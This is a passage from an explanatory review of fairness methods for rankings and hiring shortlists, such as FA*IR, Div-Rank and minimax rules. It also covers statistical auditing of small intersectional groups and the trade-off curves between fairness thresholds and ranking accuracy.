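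The fairness threshold differs from the target share p because α determines how far a ranking can fall short of that share. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, a ranking can pass a single test with as few as 3 protected candidates in 10 places, 44 in 100 or 480 in 1,000. The tolerated shortfall is 20 percentage points in the shortest list and 2 in the longest.

A long list has many prefixes, and a fair ranking can fail at any of them by chance. Zehlike and colleagues therefore lower the significance level for each prefix until a ranking generated by coin tosses fails somewhere only 10% of the time. For p = 0.5, the level falls to 2.07% in a list of 100 and to 0.96% in a list of 1,000. This weakens the rule at the top of the list, where it matters most. The top ten must include at least three protected candidates without the correction, but only two in a list of 100 and one in a list of 1,000. An employer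 whose recruiters read only the first ten names should test only those ten.

The researchers used COMPAS scores to rank about 18,000 people from lowest to highest risk of reoffending. African-Americans were 51% of the group but held 25% of the first 1,000 places. FA\*IR with p = 0.5 raised this to 46%, while NDCG, measured with the original scores, fell only from 1.00 to 0.99. But NDCG barely reflects the effect on some individuals, one of whom dropped 319 places.

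The researchers expect p to come from a law or a voluntary commitment, and they write that in a real application "there is no ambiguity" about the protected group or its minimum share. One of their examples is Spain, where women must make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger districts. But such a quota sets only p, not α. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a top ten with two women passes, so whoever chooses α can lower the effective minimum there from 40% to 20%.

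### Separate targets for several groups

The original FA\*IR handles one protected group. An employer could merge all its protected groups into one, but the highest-scoring group would then take most of the places. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups*, using the admission test scores of about 21,000 US law students. They built one top 300 with a single target for everyone except White men, and another with a target for each group. The targets in both rankings were based on the groups' actual shares of the students. The table shows how much total exposure each group gained or lost compared with a ranking by score.

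| Targets | White women | Women of colour | Men of colour | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One merged group, 51% | +5.35 | +0.54 | +0.44 | −6.33 |
| Separate groups, 35%, 8% and 8% | +4.00 | +4.70 | +4.89 | −13.58 |

White women received 85% of the gain in the merged version and 29% in the separate one.

The extension replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group, so several combinations can satisfy the test. With two protected groups, a target of one third for each and α = 0.1, the first four places pass if they include two people from the first group, two from the second, or one from each. The algorithm stores the acceptable combinations in a tree, where each path is a series of minimums for successive prefixes. When it builds a ranking, it follows the most probable branch, which here requires one person from each protected group. When it only checks someone else's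 ranking, it also accepts four places with nobody from one of the protected groups.

As in other methods, a developer covers intersections by treating each combination of attributes as a separate group. The largest test had six groups, and the method becomes awkward with more. Suppose there are 18 groups of equal size, 17 of them protected. Filling two places leaves at least 15 protected groups without one, and the test covers all the protected groups jointly. Even the best result for two places has a probability of only 2%, so every ranking would fail at α = 0.1. The researchers correct α by simulation, which would allow some rankings to pass, but the corrected value would have little relation to the one the employer chose.

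The tree can also grow exponentially with the length of the list. An organization can store and reuse it as long as its targets stay the same. But when Pastor and Bonchi tried the method on entire datasets instead of the top few hundred, they gave up after two days of computation.

### Small applicant pools

Coin tosses are a poor model for a small pool of applicants. If three of ten applicants are women and all three already have places, the chance that the next person is a woman is zero, not 30%. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, therefore compare a ranking with a random shuffle of the actual applicants:

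chance that the next person is protected = protected applicants left / all applicants left

A shuffle varies less than coin tosses, so the test becomes stricter. Suppose half of 50 applicants are women and the employer shortlists 30 people. At α = 0.1, a single coin-toss test requires at least 11 women on the shortlist, and a shuffle test requires at least 13. The difference starts to matter when the shortlist includes more than about 10% of the applicants, or when the protected group is very small.

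Cartier van Dissel and colleagues tried both versions on three cohorts at an elite university, ranked by grades. Their fairness score is the share of random shuffles that look at least as unfair as the real ranking, and they count a ranking as unfair if its score is below 10%.

| Cohort | Position of the protected group | Shuffle test | Coin-toss test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Poorer students, under-represented | Unfair (4.1%) | Unfair |
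| B | Poorer students, close to their share | Fair (over 70%) | Fair |
| C | Women, over-represented | Unfair (1.7%) | Fair |

The verdicts differ only for cohort C, where every woman ranked in roughly the top 70% and only men ranked below that. The coin-toss test misses this because it sets no expectation for the bottom of the list. "Unfair" is a strong word for this result, though, because the researchers assume that group membership should not influence rank. The ranking would be judged unfair even if the women had simply earned better grades.

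They also propose a softer quota. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are protected and the target is 50%. With a fixed quota, protected applicants take half of the places until all 30 are placed, at around place 60, and the last 40 places go entirely to others. The softer version gives each protected applicant 2.33 times the weight of an unprotected applicant in the draw. Protected applicants then have a 50% chance of taking the first place, but this chance falls further down the list, and their share of the places filled moves towards 30%, their share of the pool. So far the method handles only one attribute with two values.

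### Why overlapping groups are harder

An employer may want minimums for women, Black applicants and applicants with disabilities at once. The best list is harder to find because these groups overlap.

Suppose a shortlist of two must include a woman, a Black candidate and a candidate with a disability. The highest-scoring applicant is a White woman without a disability. If she gets the first place, the second has to go to a Black applicant with a disability, and there may be none. A Black woman and a White man with a disability would have met all three minimums. This can't happen with disjoint groups, because each person counts towards only one minimum, so it is always right to take the highest-scoring remaining member of a group.

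In *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017) study how to find the most valuable ranking when the user sets a lower and an upper limit on the number of people from each group in every prefix of the ranking. For disjoint groups, they give an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the number of people and places. If a person can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any ranking satisfies the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

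They proved this by translating a known hard problem into a ranking problem. The hard problem is to choose a given number of sets from a collection so that no two share an element. If each set becomes a person, each element becomes a group, and the list may include at most one person from each group, then finding a valid ranking solves the original problem.

Celis and colleagues also give a fast approximate method for upper limits, but its guarantee is weak for an employer with a legal obligation. In the worst case, when each person belongs to up to three groups, its ranking may have only a fifth of the best possible value and include twice as many people from a group as the limit allows.

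However, the result concerns the worst case, and many shortlists are much easier to reorder. Two people with the same combination of attributes differ only in their scores, so the computer only has to decide how many places each combination gets. With 18 combinations, an ordinary computer can check the roughly 13 million partial solutions for a top ten, but not the roughly 8 × 10²⁰ for a top 100. With only four combinations, a top 100 has fewer than 5 million. Kotary and colleagues' SPOFR avoids the difficulty by limiting average exposure across randomly drawn rankings instead of counting people in a single list.

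### Letting the data choose the groups

All these methods take the groups and their minimum shares as given. Pastor and Bonchi object that these are the hardest things to know, especially when many subgroups may face discrimination, and ask how much representation is "enough". Their algorithm, Div-Rank, changes candidates' scores instead of filling quotas. It starts from each group's divergence:

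divergence of a group = mean score of the group − mean score of all candidates

It then proceeds as follows:

1. List every group, including overlapping ones, that makes up at least 1% of the candidates.
2. Calculate each group's divergence and divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the result could vary by chance. If a group is below average and the ratio is more than 2 in size, treat the group as disadvantaged.
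3. Take the disadvantaged group with the lowest mean and add the same number of points to each member's score, enough to bring the group up to the average. Subtract an equal amount from everyone else, so that the overall mean stays the same.
4. If this would push another group below the previous minimum, add fewer points.
5. Recalculate the divergences and repeat until no group is disadvantaged or no further step is possible.

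Their main example uses the same law-school data, with 21,791 students, eight ethnic categories and two genders. Eleven groups started out significantly below average. The table shows the divergence of five groups.

| Group | Share of students | Original | After one step | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 4% | −7.70 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| African-American men | 2% | −6.77 | −7.07 | −0.19 |
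| All women | 44% | −0.49 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| White women | 35% | +0.48 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| White men | 49% | +0.96 | +0.67 | +0.15 |

Women as a whole scored below average, but White women scored above it. If a law school had considered only gender, it might have added 0.49 points to every woman's score and lowered men's scores to compensate. Because White women are about 80% of the women, they would have received about 80% of the added points, moving from 0.48 to 0.97 points above average. African-American women would still have been 7.21 points below average, and African-American men would have fallen from 6.77 to 7.16 points below.

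These results strongly support searching the data before deciding whom to help. Div-Rank found the two worst-off groups without anyone specifying them beforehand, and after 12 steps no group was significantly below average. The new ranking also stayed fairly close to the old one. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88, so about 6% of student pairs changed their relative order.

The algorithm had the same success on four other real datasets and a simulated one. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm stops when no group is significantly below average, which is the same test the researchers use to evaluate it. In the law-school data, an older method that aligns the groups' whole score distributions did almost as well, leaving one disadvantaged group, with a τ of 0.87.

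In the original law-school ranking, African-American students held none of the first 300 places. In the reordered ranking they held 19% of them, about three times their share of the students, and nine of the first ten. White students' share fell from 94% to 63%, although they are 84% of the students. The selection rate for the top 300 was then about 4.3% for African-American students and 1.0% for White students. That is an impact ratio of 0.24, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

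As with LFR, equal average scores don't ensure that groups are balanced at the top of the ranking, because adding the same number of points to everyone in a group doesn't change the spread of their scores. Pastor and Bonchi designed Div-Rank for the whole ranking and also tested a version for the top k, in which everyone below the cutoff counts as zero. But a law school that used the standard version to admit 300 students would have replaced one large disparity with another, without any warning from the algorithm.

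### The choices that remain

Div-Rank has no setting called a fairness threshold, but the significance level acts as one. A group counts as disadvantaged only if its gap is more than twice the standard error, so the algorithm accepts any smaller gap. The published test results imply that the largest acceptable gap was about 0.13 points for all women, 0.41 for African-American women and 0.81 for Hispanic women. The limit is about six times as large for Hispanic women as for all women only because there are fewer Hispanic women.

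The minimum group size is another choice. In the law-school data, a 1% minimum is 218 people. The data include American Indian and Puerto Rican students, but neither group is among the eleven that the algorithm helped, probably because each is too small. Pastor and Bonchi tried minimums from 0.1% to 30% and report that no disadvantaged group remained at any of them. But at 30%, the algorithm doesn't examine African-American students, who are 6% of the total, so their scores can remain far below average without the algorithm detecting a disadvantaged group.

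Pastor and Bonchi also assume that no group is more or less skilled than another, so they attribute any significant difference in average scores to bias or past inequality and set the target gap at zero. The assumption may be reasonable for a test that reflects unequal schooling, but like the choice of legitimate causes in CIFRank, it is a judgement that the data can't confirm. Zehlike and colleagues leave this question open, since a user of FA\*IR can set p below a group's share of the applicants.

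Someone also has to choose which attributes to search and when to stop. Pastor and Bonchi suggest that users who want to stay close to the original ranking can end the process early, once the order has changed by a set amount, which would be another threshold.

Their data-driven search is therefore much more useful for choosing which groups to examine than for deciding how much disparity to accept. An organization could use it to find the groups and then set explicit limits for them.

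### Improving the worst-off group

Pastor and Bonchi's goal of raising the lowest group as far as possible is a form of minimax fairness, named for minimizing the maximum loss that any group suffers. A minimax rule chooses, from the available models or rankings, the one in which the worst-off group does best. This is attractive here because the rule doesn't depend on a gap between groups, so it doesn't need an ε.

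Suppose a developer can choose between three models with different accuracy for two groups:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

Under the minimax rule, the developer chooses model 2, because 0.74 is the best result the worse-off group can get. A limit of ε = 0.05 on the gap would force the developer to choose model 3, which is worse for both groups, whereas minimax fairness never closes a gap by making everyone worse off.

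This advantage mostly disappears when groups compete for places. A shortlist has a fixed number of places, so an employer can always raise the lowest selection rate by taking a place from a group with a higher one, as long as the lowest group has applicants left. Applied to selection rates, the minimax rule requires the employer to continue until the rates are as equal as whole numbers of people allow, which limits the gap to almost zero. Div-Rank's goal has the same effect. The overall mean is fixed, so the lowest group can't reach the average unless every other group comes down to it, and only the significance test lets the algorithm stop sooner.

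The rule also sets no limit on how much other groups may lose. In the example with three models, group A loses 0.10 in accuracy so that group B can gain 0.04, and the rule would make the same choice if group B gained only 0.001. Pastor and Bonchi recognize this problem, since their formal goal also includes keeping the ranking close to the original. They note that one can pursue either fairness or closeness while using the other as a constraint, which requires someone to say how much change is acceptable. Div-Rank pursues only fairness and measures closeness afterwards.

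Finally, the minimax rule ranks the options but doesn't determine whether any of them is good enough. A developer can use it to choose model 2, but an auditor who sees only model 2 can't use it to decide whether an accuracy of 0.74 for group B should pass. The auditor needs a limit on the gap or a minimum for each group, such as the one Himmelreich and colleagues propose.

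## Small groups and the limits of testing a threshold

A rule such as "every group's impact ratio must be at least 0.8" applies to groups of any size, but when a group has only 12 people, it may be impossible to tell whether the organization complies.

### A group of twelve

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and the employer interviews 400 of them. Gender, race, disability and age band divide the applicants into 72 intersectional groups, as in the earlier example. In one group, three of the 12 applicants get interviews, a rate of 0.25. Among the larger groups, the highest rate is 0.417, or 50 of 120 applicants. The impact ratio is 0.25/0.417 = 0.60, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

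Each interview changes this ratio by 0.2, so one more would have brought it to 0.80 and two more to 1. A confidence interval shows which true ratios are compatible with such a result, where the true ratio is the one the model would produce over a very large number of similar applicants. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

√(1/3 − 1/12 + 1/50 − 1/120) = 0.512

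The 95% interval runs from 0.60 × e^(−1.96 × 0.512) to 0.60 × e^(1.96 × 0.512), or 0.22 to 1.64. The data are compatible with both severe discrimination against the group and favouritism towards it. About 96% of the variance comes from the group of 12, so more data on the larger group would barely narrow the interval.

An auditor who ignores the interval and compares the ratio with 0.8 will often be wrong. If the true ratio were 1, a group of 12 would still fail about 19% of the time. If it were 0.6, the group would pass about 35% of the time. If the whole pool grew in proportion and the observed ratio stayed at 0.60, the employer would need about 3,900 applicants for the interval to exclude 1, which would show a disparity, and about 12,100 for it to exclude 0.8, which would show that the disparity exceeds the limit.

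### Testing dozens of groups

If an auditor tests 72 groups at the 5% significance level and none faces a real disparity, three or four will still fail the test on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^72, or 97.5%.

Chance variation in small groups most affects measures that compare the highest and lowest groups. Suppose all 72 groups have 14 members and a true selection rate of 0.40. By chance, the lowest group will typically get one or two interviews and the highest about ten. The worst-group impact ratio will be 0.2 or lower about four times in five, although the model treats every group identically.

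Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every summary measure they examined, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the average deviation. For the variance between groups, they give the size of the error:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example, the second term is 0.4 × 0.6/14 = 0.017, which corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.13 between groups that don't differ. Their correction subtracts this term and the extra noise that arises when an auditor resamples the data to estimate a confidence interval. On census income data, uncorrected measures indicated significant differences in a model's performance between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

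The simplest protection against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For the group of 12, this widens the interval to between 0.11 and 3.4. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the groups by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a disparity at least as large. It then compares the smallest p-value with a limit of 0.05/72, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/72, and so on, and flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. This controls the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups rather than the chance of any false alarm at all. Under either correction, adding groups to an audit makes it harder to prove harm to the groups already in it.

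### Adapting the test to the group's size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a test of whether a group's selection rate differs from everyone else's. The test starts by counting the people selected and the people rejected, both inside and outside the group.

If every count is at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error:

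√(r(1 − r)/n + r′(1 − r′)/n′)

Here r and n are the group's selection rate and size, and r′ and n′ are the same quantities for everyone else. At the 5% level, the test flags a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors.

If any count is below 30, the auditor uses a Bayesian test. The test starts by treating all selection rates as equally likely, then updates this assumption with the four counts. It draws many plausible pairs of rates and takes the middle 95% of the gaps between them. The test flags the group if this range excludes zero. For the 12 applicants, the observed gap is −0.15 and the range is about −0.31 to +0.14, so the test doesn't flag them.

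The switch is necessary because the Wald formula can badly understate the uncertainty for small groups. If a model selects nobody from a group of two, r(1 − r) is zero, so the formula gives no uncertainty for the group's true rate. The table gives 95% intervals for the gap in three groups from the census income data.

| Group | Size | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
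| Asian-Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

Ferrara and colleagues compared their procedure with a fixed limit of 0.1 on 20 random splits of the income data and COMPAS into training and test sets. The fixed limit flagged small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance, and it missed a large group with a smaller but statistically clear gap. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed limit gave a different result in about half of the splits, while their procedure gave the same result in all of them. Ferrara (2026) describes the weakness of fixed limits as an "illusion of precision" in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

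Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. When a model rejects 90% of people overall, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can detect a disadvantage. An employer that interviewed 100 of 1,000 applicants could therefore turn away all 12 members of a small group without failing the test. Even with no discrimination, this would happen 28% of the time (0.9^12).

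Ferrara and colleagues say their threshold is no longer arbitrary, but the significance level and the group's size now determine it, much as α does in FA\*IR. The test can detect a disparity but can't establish that it is too large. With 100,000 people in the group and 100,000 outside it, a gap of half a percentage point would count as a violation.

### Some disparity or too much

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, put the accepted limit into the hypotheses themselves:

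- Null hypothesis: 0 ≤ disparity ≤ ε
- Alternative: disparity > ε

They then distinguish certifying a violation from screening for risk. Certification may have legal or financial consequences, so the test should rarely flag an organization wrongly. Screening is an early warning, where missing a violation may be worse than raising a false alarm.

The certification test uses empirical likelihood. It measures how well a possible disparity fits the data by giving each person in the group a weight so that the weighted average equals that disparity. The more unequal the weights have to be, the worse the fit. The test compares the best fit among disparities from 0 to ε with the best fit among all disparities from 0 upwards. Tang and colleagues set the critical value for a disparity of exactly ε, the acceptable case that is easiest to mistake for a violation. In large samples, this limits the risk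 of a false certification to at most 5%.

The result is a lower bound on the disparity. If the bound is above ε, the auditor certifies a violation. A bound between 0 and ε is evidence of a disparity but not of a violation, and a bound of 0 is evidence of neither.

Tang and colleagues screen a group by pairing up its members. The sums of the pairs' results estimate the group's disparity, and they count as evidence only if the estimate is clearly above ε. The differences within pairs always count, which is odd because the difference between two members of the same group doesn't measure how the group compares with others. As a result, the test flags about 5% of groups with an acceptable disparity more or less at random, even if their disparity is zero.

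In one simulation, Tang and colleagues divided 1,000 people into 26 separate groups of about 38 and set ε at 0.25, a quarter of the standard deviation of individual results. They ran 100 audits for each situation and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the tests. "Strong screening" is a version that reacts more sharply once the estimate is clearly above ε.

| True disparity in every group | What the figures show | Certification | Screening | Strong screening |
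|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Audits with a false alarm | 0% | 23% | 30% |
| 0.25 (exactly the limit) | Audits with a false alarm | 5% | 27% | 90% |
| 0.30 | Violations found | 1% | 3% | 16% |
| 0.50 | Violations found | 29% | 32% | 59% |
| 0.85 | Violations found | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Certification raised no more false alarms than its guarantee allows, but it missed 71% of the groups whose disparity was twice the limit. These groups were three times the size of the group of 12. An organization that passes such an audit may therefore still be well over its limit.

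The limit, ε, is an input that Tang and colleagues expect to come from the legal, ethical or practical context. In their COMPAS example, among people rated as likely to reoffend, the rating proved correct more often for African-American than for White defendants. With 90% confidence, the difference was at least 2.5 percentage points, which is a certified violation if ε is 1 point but not if ε is 3 points.

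The guarantee for testing many groups at once also requires that no one belongs to more than one group. It therefore covers the 72 intersectional groups but not an audit that tests women, Black people and Black women together.

### Rankings that express uncertainty

Uncertainty also affects the ranking itself. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* warns that sorting people by predicted relevance can be unfair when the model is less certain about one group than another, which is likely if that group has few training examples. Suppose two groups have 20 applicants each, ten of them qualified. In the first group, the model gives ten people a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other ten 0.1. It can't tell the members of the second group apart, so it gives each one 0.5. Both sets of predictions are right on average, but the top ten places all go to the first group.

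*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, by Singh, Kempe and Joachims, proposed a lottery that reflects this uncertainty. *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, by Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), adapts the lottery to models that sort people into classes, such as "irrelevant", "suitable" and "extremely relevant". The computer draws a class for each person using that person's predicted probabilities, ranks people by class and breaks ties at random. In the example, the second group would get about half of the first ten places on average.

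The lottery also makes rankings less sensitive to noise. Devic and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks that differed only in the randomness of training, then ranked 30 people with each network. On census data, the largest change in any person's chance of getting a given rank averaged 0.01 with the lottery and 0.95 with ordinary sorting.

The paper's main theorem covers many groups, including overlapping ones. It requires a multiaccurate predictor, one whose average predicted probability for each class is close to the truth in every listed group. The theorem then guarantees that each group's chance of each rank is close to what a lottery based on the true probabilities would give. Groups can still be ranked unequally, because the ranking reproduces any real difference in qualifications and the theorem sets no limit ε on the gap between groups.

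The guarantee is also weak for small groups. Multiaccuracy limits a group's average error multiplied by the group's share of the population. If this limit is 0.001 and the group is 1.2% of the population, like the 12 applicants, the predictions can still underestimate its members' chance of being suitable by 8 percentage points on average. The same weighting by group size weakens the measure by Kearns and colleagues.

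The error in the ranking can be larger still. For a person picked at random from the list, consider the chance that this person belongs to the group and holds a given rank. The theorem limits the error in that chance to:

number of classes × number of people ranked × multiaccuracy limit

With two classes, 20 people and a multiaccuracy limit of 0.001, the result is 0.04. The chance itself can't exceed 0.05, because only one of the 20 people can hold the rank. A useful guarantee would need a much stricter limit. Stricter limits require more training data, as do longer lists of groups. Devic and colleagues tested the lottery's stability and accuracy on real data, but not its fairness to groups.

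### Missing and guessed group labels

All these calculations assume the auditor knows each applicant's group. If three of the 12 applicants don't state their group, nine remain. The impact ratio then rises to 0.80 if the employer rejected all three, and falls to zero if those three were the only ones of the 12 who got interviews.

Guessing the labels, for example from names, creates a different error. Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of the group's members but also labels 2% of other applicants as members. It will label about 31 people as members, of whom only 11 are. If the true selection rates are 0.25 for members and 0.40 for everyone else, the apparent impact ratio will be about 0.83. The group then passes the four-fifths rule, and the estimate looks more reliable than before because it seems to be based on 31 people.

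Auditors often work with probabilities of group membership instead of firm guesses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) warns that these probabilities can be much less accurate for the smallest groups, which can substantially distort the estimated disparity. The paper includes a sensitivity analysis that recalculates the disparity under different assumptions about the probabilities' accuracy, but notes that the resulting range of estimates may be too wide to be useful for small groups.

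Wrong labels also undermine methods that correct rankings. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) cites earlier research in which fair ranking with inferred labels lost its guarantees and could even increase a protected group's disadvantage. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* proposes a ranking method for labels that contain errors, but assumes the errors are random and independent. That assumption is unlikely to hold when labels are guessed from names, since a program that misreads a name will misread it for everyone who has it.

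### Pool, exempt or accept the error

An auditor can pool a small group with a similar one. Suppose 48 other applicants differ from the 12 only in age band, and 20 of them get interviews. The combined group of 60 has an impact ratio of 0.92 and passes. This protects the larger group as a whole but hides any harm specific to the 12. Pooling several hiring rounds avoids this problem, but the employer would have to use the same model throughout. Even if the small group's ratio stayed at 0.60, it would take four rounds of 1,000 applicants each to show that the ratio is below 1, and 13 rounds to show that it is below 0.8.

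The auditor can also exempt small groups. Tang and colleagues did this in part of their COMPAS analysis, leaving out six groups of women that each had fewer than eight members. In the hiring example, a minimum of 30 members would exempt at least 39 of the 72 groups. Lum and colleagues warn that such exclusions can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. An exemption also shows employers which applicants they can reject without an audit detecting it.

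Finally, the auditor can test every group and accept a wide margin of error, but then someone has to decide how to treat inconclusive results. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two rules. An optimist assumes that a model is fair until the data prove otherwise, while a pessimist assumes that it is unfair until the data prove it fair. Suppose every group must have a selection rate of at least 0.30. With their formula, the optimist would pass an employer that interviewed only two of the 12 applicants. The pessimist would require seven interviews, a rate of 0.58, although the employer interviews only 40% of applicants overall.

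For any number from two to six, the verdict depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof. The optimist's rule leaves the risk of undetected discrimination with the 12 applicants, while the pessimist's rule pressures the employer to favour them over others, who may be equally qualified.

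## What a stricter threshold costs in accuracy

Even when groups are large enough to test, an organization may hesitate to set a strict threshold, because moving one applicant up moves another down, often one with a higher score. A trade-off curve shows the loss in accuracy by giving the highest accuracy that any ranking can reach at each fairness threshold ε.

### Eight candidates

Suppose eight people, two from each of four groups, apply for a job. Those in group A score 10 and 9, those in B 8 and 7, those in C 6 and 5, and those in D 4 and 3. Sorting by score gives A the first two places and D the last two. Mean exposure is 0.82 for A and 0.32 for D, so the exposure gap is 0.49. The NDCG of this ranking is 1.

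The employer can narrow the gap by pairing high places with low ones. The most equal single ordering gives A ranks 1 and 8, B ranks 2 and 7, C ranks 3 and 6, and D ranks 4 and 5. The gap falls to 0.25 and NDCG to 0.96. The gap cannot be smaller in a single ordering because the group with first place averages at least 0.66 in exposure, even if its other member comes last, and no arrangement of the remaining places lifts the lowest group above 0.41.

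An employer that sets ε = 0.2 therefore needs a lottery. One that works uses four coin tosses:

- The stronger candidates from A and B toss for ranks 1 and 2.
- The stronger candidates from C and D toss for ranks 3 and 4.
- The weaker candidates from A and B toss for ranks 5 and 6.
- The weaker candidates from C and D toss for ranks 7 and 8.

The lottery has a gap in expected exposure of just under 0.20 and an average NDCG of 0.96, so it is about as accurate as the most equal single ordering. But every draw has a gap of at least 0.25.

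A completely random order has an expected gap of zero and an average NDCG of about 0.88. The employer could raise NDCG to 0.90 and keep the expected gap at zero by shuffling the four stronger candidates among the first four places and the four weaker ones among the last four. The table gives the highest NDCG that any lottery can achieve.

| Fairness threshold ε | Highest average NDCG |
|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1.000 |
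| 0.4 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.979 |
| 0.2 | 0.959 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 |
| 0 | 0.904 |

The curve is nearly flat at the loose end and steepest at the strict end. Lowering ε by 0.01 reduces NDCG by 0.0007 when ε is near 0.49 and by 0.0028 when it is near zero. The first reductions in ε come from swapping people with almost equal scores, such as the 9 from A and the 8 from B. Later ones require swapping people whose scores are further apart.

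A random order reaches an NDCG of 0.88, so the loss of 0.04, from 1 to 0.96, is about a third of the difference between the best order and a random one. The loss appears larger if the employer interviews only four people. Under the most equal single ordering, the average score of the four interviewees is 7 instead of 8.5, and NDCG for the top four alone is 0.87.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the measure of disparity. The same ordering gives every group one of the top four places, so all selection rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1, which passes the four-fifths rule. However, its exposure ratio is only 0.62. An employer that cares about interviews but not exposure could fill the top four places with the best candidate from each group and sort by score within each half of the list. This would give an NDCG of 0.98 and an exposure gap of 0.32.

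### More groups, higher cost

Dividing the same eight people into smaller groups makes the same threshold lower accuracy more. The next table compares the results for two groups (A with B, and C with D), the original four, and eight groups of one.

| Number of groups | NDCG at ε = 0.2 | NDCG at ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.987 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.959 | 0.904 |
| 8 | 0.939 | 0.884 |

With eight groups, a threshold of zero requires equal expected exposure for every person, and scores then have no influence at all.

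Kotary and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested SPOFR, the ranker with a built-in disparity limit, on web pages from Microsoft's Bing. Expected DCG fell as they raised the number of groups from two to seven, but the gap closed once the limit was loose. They point out that DCG can fall without the model predicting any worse. Each added constraint rules out some rankings, so the best one left can't be better than before.

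If an organization keeps ε fixed but moves from two gender groups to 18 combinations of gender, race and disability, it should expect to lose more accuracy, even if nobody's scores have changed.

### Published curves

Researchers trace the trade-off between fairness and accuracy by training the same model many times with different settings. Kotary and colleagues varied SPOFR's fairness limit directly, on German credit records and on the Bing data. Even strict limits reduced accuracy only slightly, and accuracy rose steadily as they relaxed the limit, coming very close to the theoretical maximum.

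They suggest that this good result may be due to the benchmark tasks being too easy, and they call for harder datasets. Their limits don't translate directly to the example above because they model exposure as 1/(1 + rank), which gives tenth place 18% of first place's exposure, compared with 29% on the usual curve.

Counterintuitively, making exposure proportional to a group's average merit reduced accuracy more than making exposure equal across groups. In the data tested, the majority group had higher average merit, so the merit-based rule could push minority items further down the ranking regardless of each item's relevance.

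The curves for the penalty methods are less regular. Memarrast and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 10 for their own method and Fair-PG-Rank, and up to a million for DELTR. They also included a version of Singh and Joachims's reordering method, with weights up to 0.2. Each cell gives the NDCG at the method's fairest setting, with the remaining exposure gap in brackets.

| Method | Adult income data | COMPAS | German credit data |
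|---|---|---|---|
| Memarrast and colleagues | 0.839 (0.031) | 0.789 (0.032) | 0.912 (0.029) |
| Fair-PG-Rank | 0.721 (0.068) | 0.696 (0.030) | 0.838 (0.031) |
| DELTR | 0.869 (0.155) | 0.815 (0.160) | 0.933 (0.128) |
| Reordering | 0.896 (0.149) | 0.818 (0.158) | 0.927 (0.108) |

On COMPAS, the first two methods reach almost the same gap, but their NDCG differs by 0.09. Since both rankings are about equally fair, the lower score comes from a worse method, not from greater fairness. On average, four of the ten people on each list were relevant, and a random order of such a list has an NDCG of about 0.71. At its fairest setting, Fair-PG-Rank had therefore lost nearly all its advantage over a random order on the income and COMPAS data.

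The comparison with DELTR gives a better idea of how much a stricter threshold reduces accuracy, although the method differs as well as the strictness. On the income data, reducing the gap from 0.155 to 0.031 lowers NDCG by 0.03.

Zhang and colleagues, who penalize disparity only in the top k, report small losses in accuracy for film recommendations. The table compares results without the penalty to results with a penalty weight of 100,000.

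| Places counted | NDCG, no penalty | NDCG, with penalty | Fall in disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.591 | 0.585 | 39% |
| 200 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 65% |

NDCG falls by about 1% in each row. The reported standard deviations for NDCG are around 0.05, several times larger than any of these differences, so the exact loss is uncertain. In the same experiment, DELTR's NDCG for the top 100 rose from 0.553 to 0.566 with its penalty added, while its disparity hardly changed, so an organization can't use this curve to predict how much accuracy it would lose with a stricter threshold.

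Each of these curves shows what one training procedure achieved, and the true trade-off curve may lie well above it.

### Why sorting by score misses part of the curve

A stricter fairness threshold reduces accuracy for most ranking models, according to *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026). These models score each person on that person's own features and then sort by score. This works well for accuracy because each person contributes to DCG separately, but not for disparity, which depends on who else is on the list.

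The problem appears even with three equally qualified people, one from group A and two from group B. The table gives the exposure gap for each order.

| Order | Exposure gap |
|---|---|
| A, B, B | 0.43 |
| B, B, A | 0.32 |
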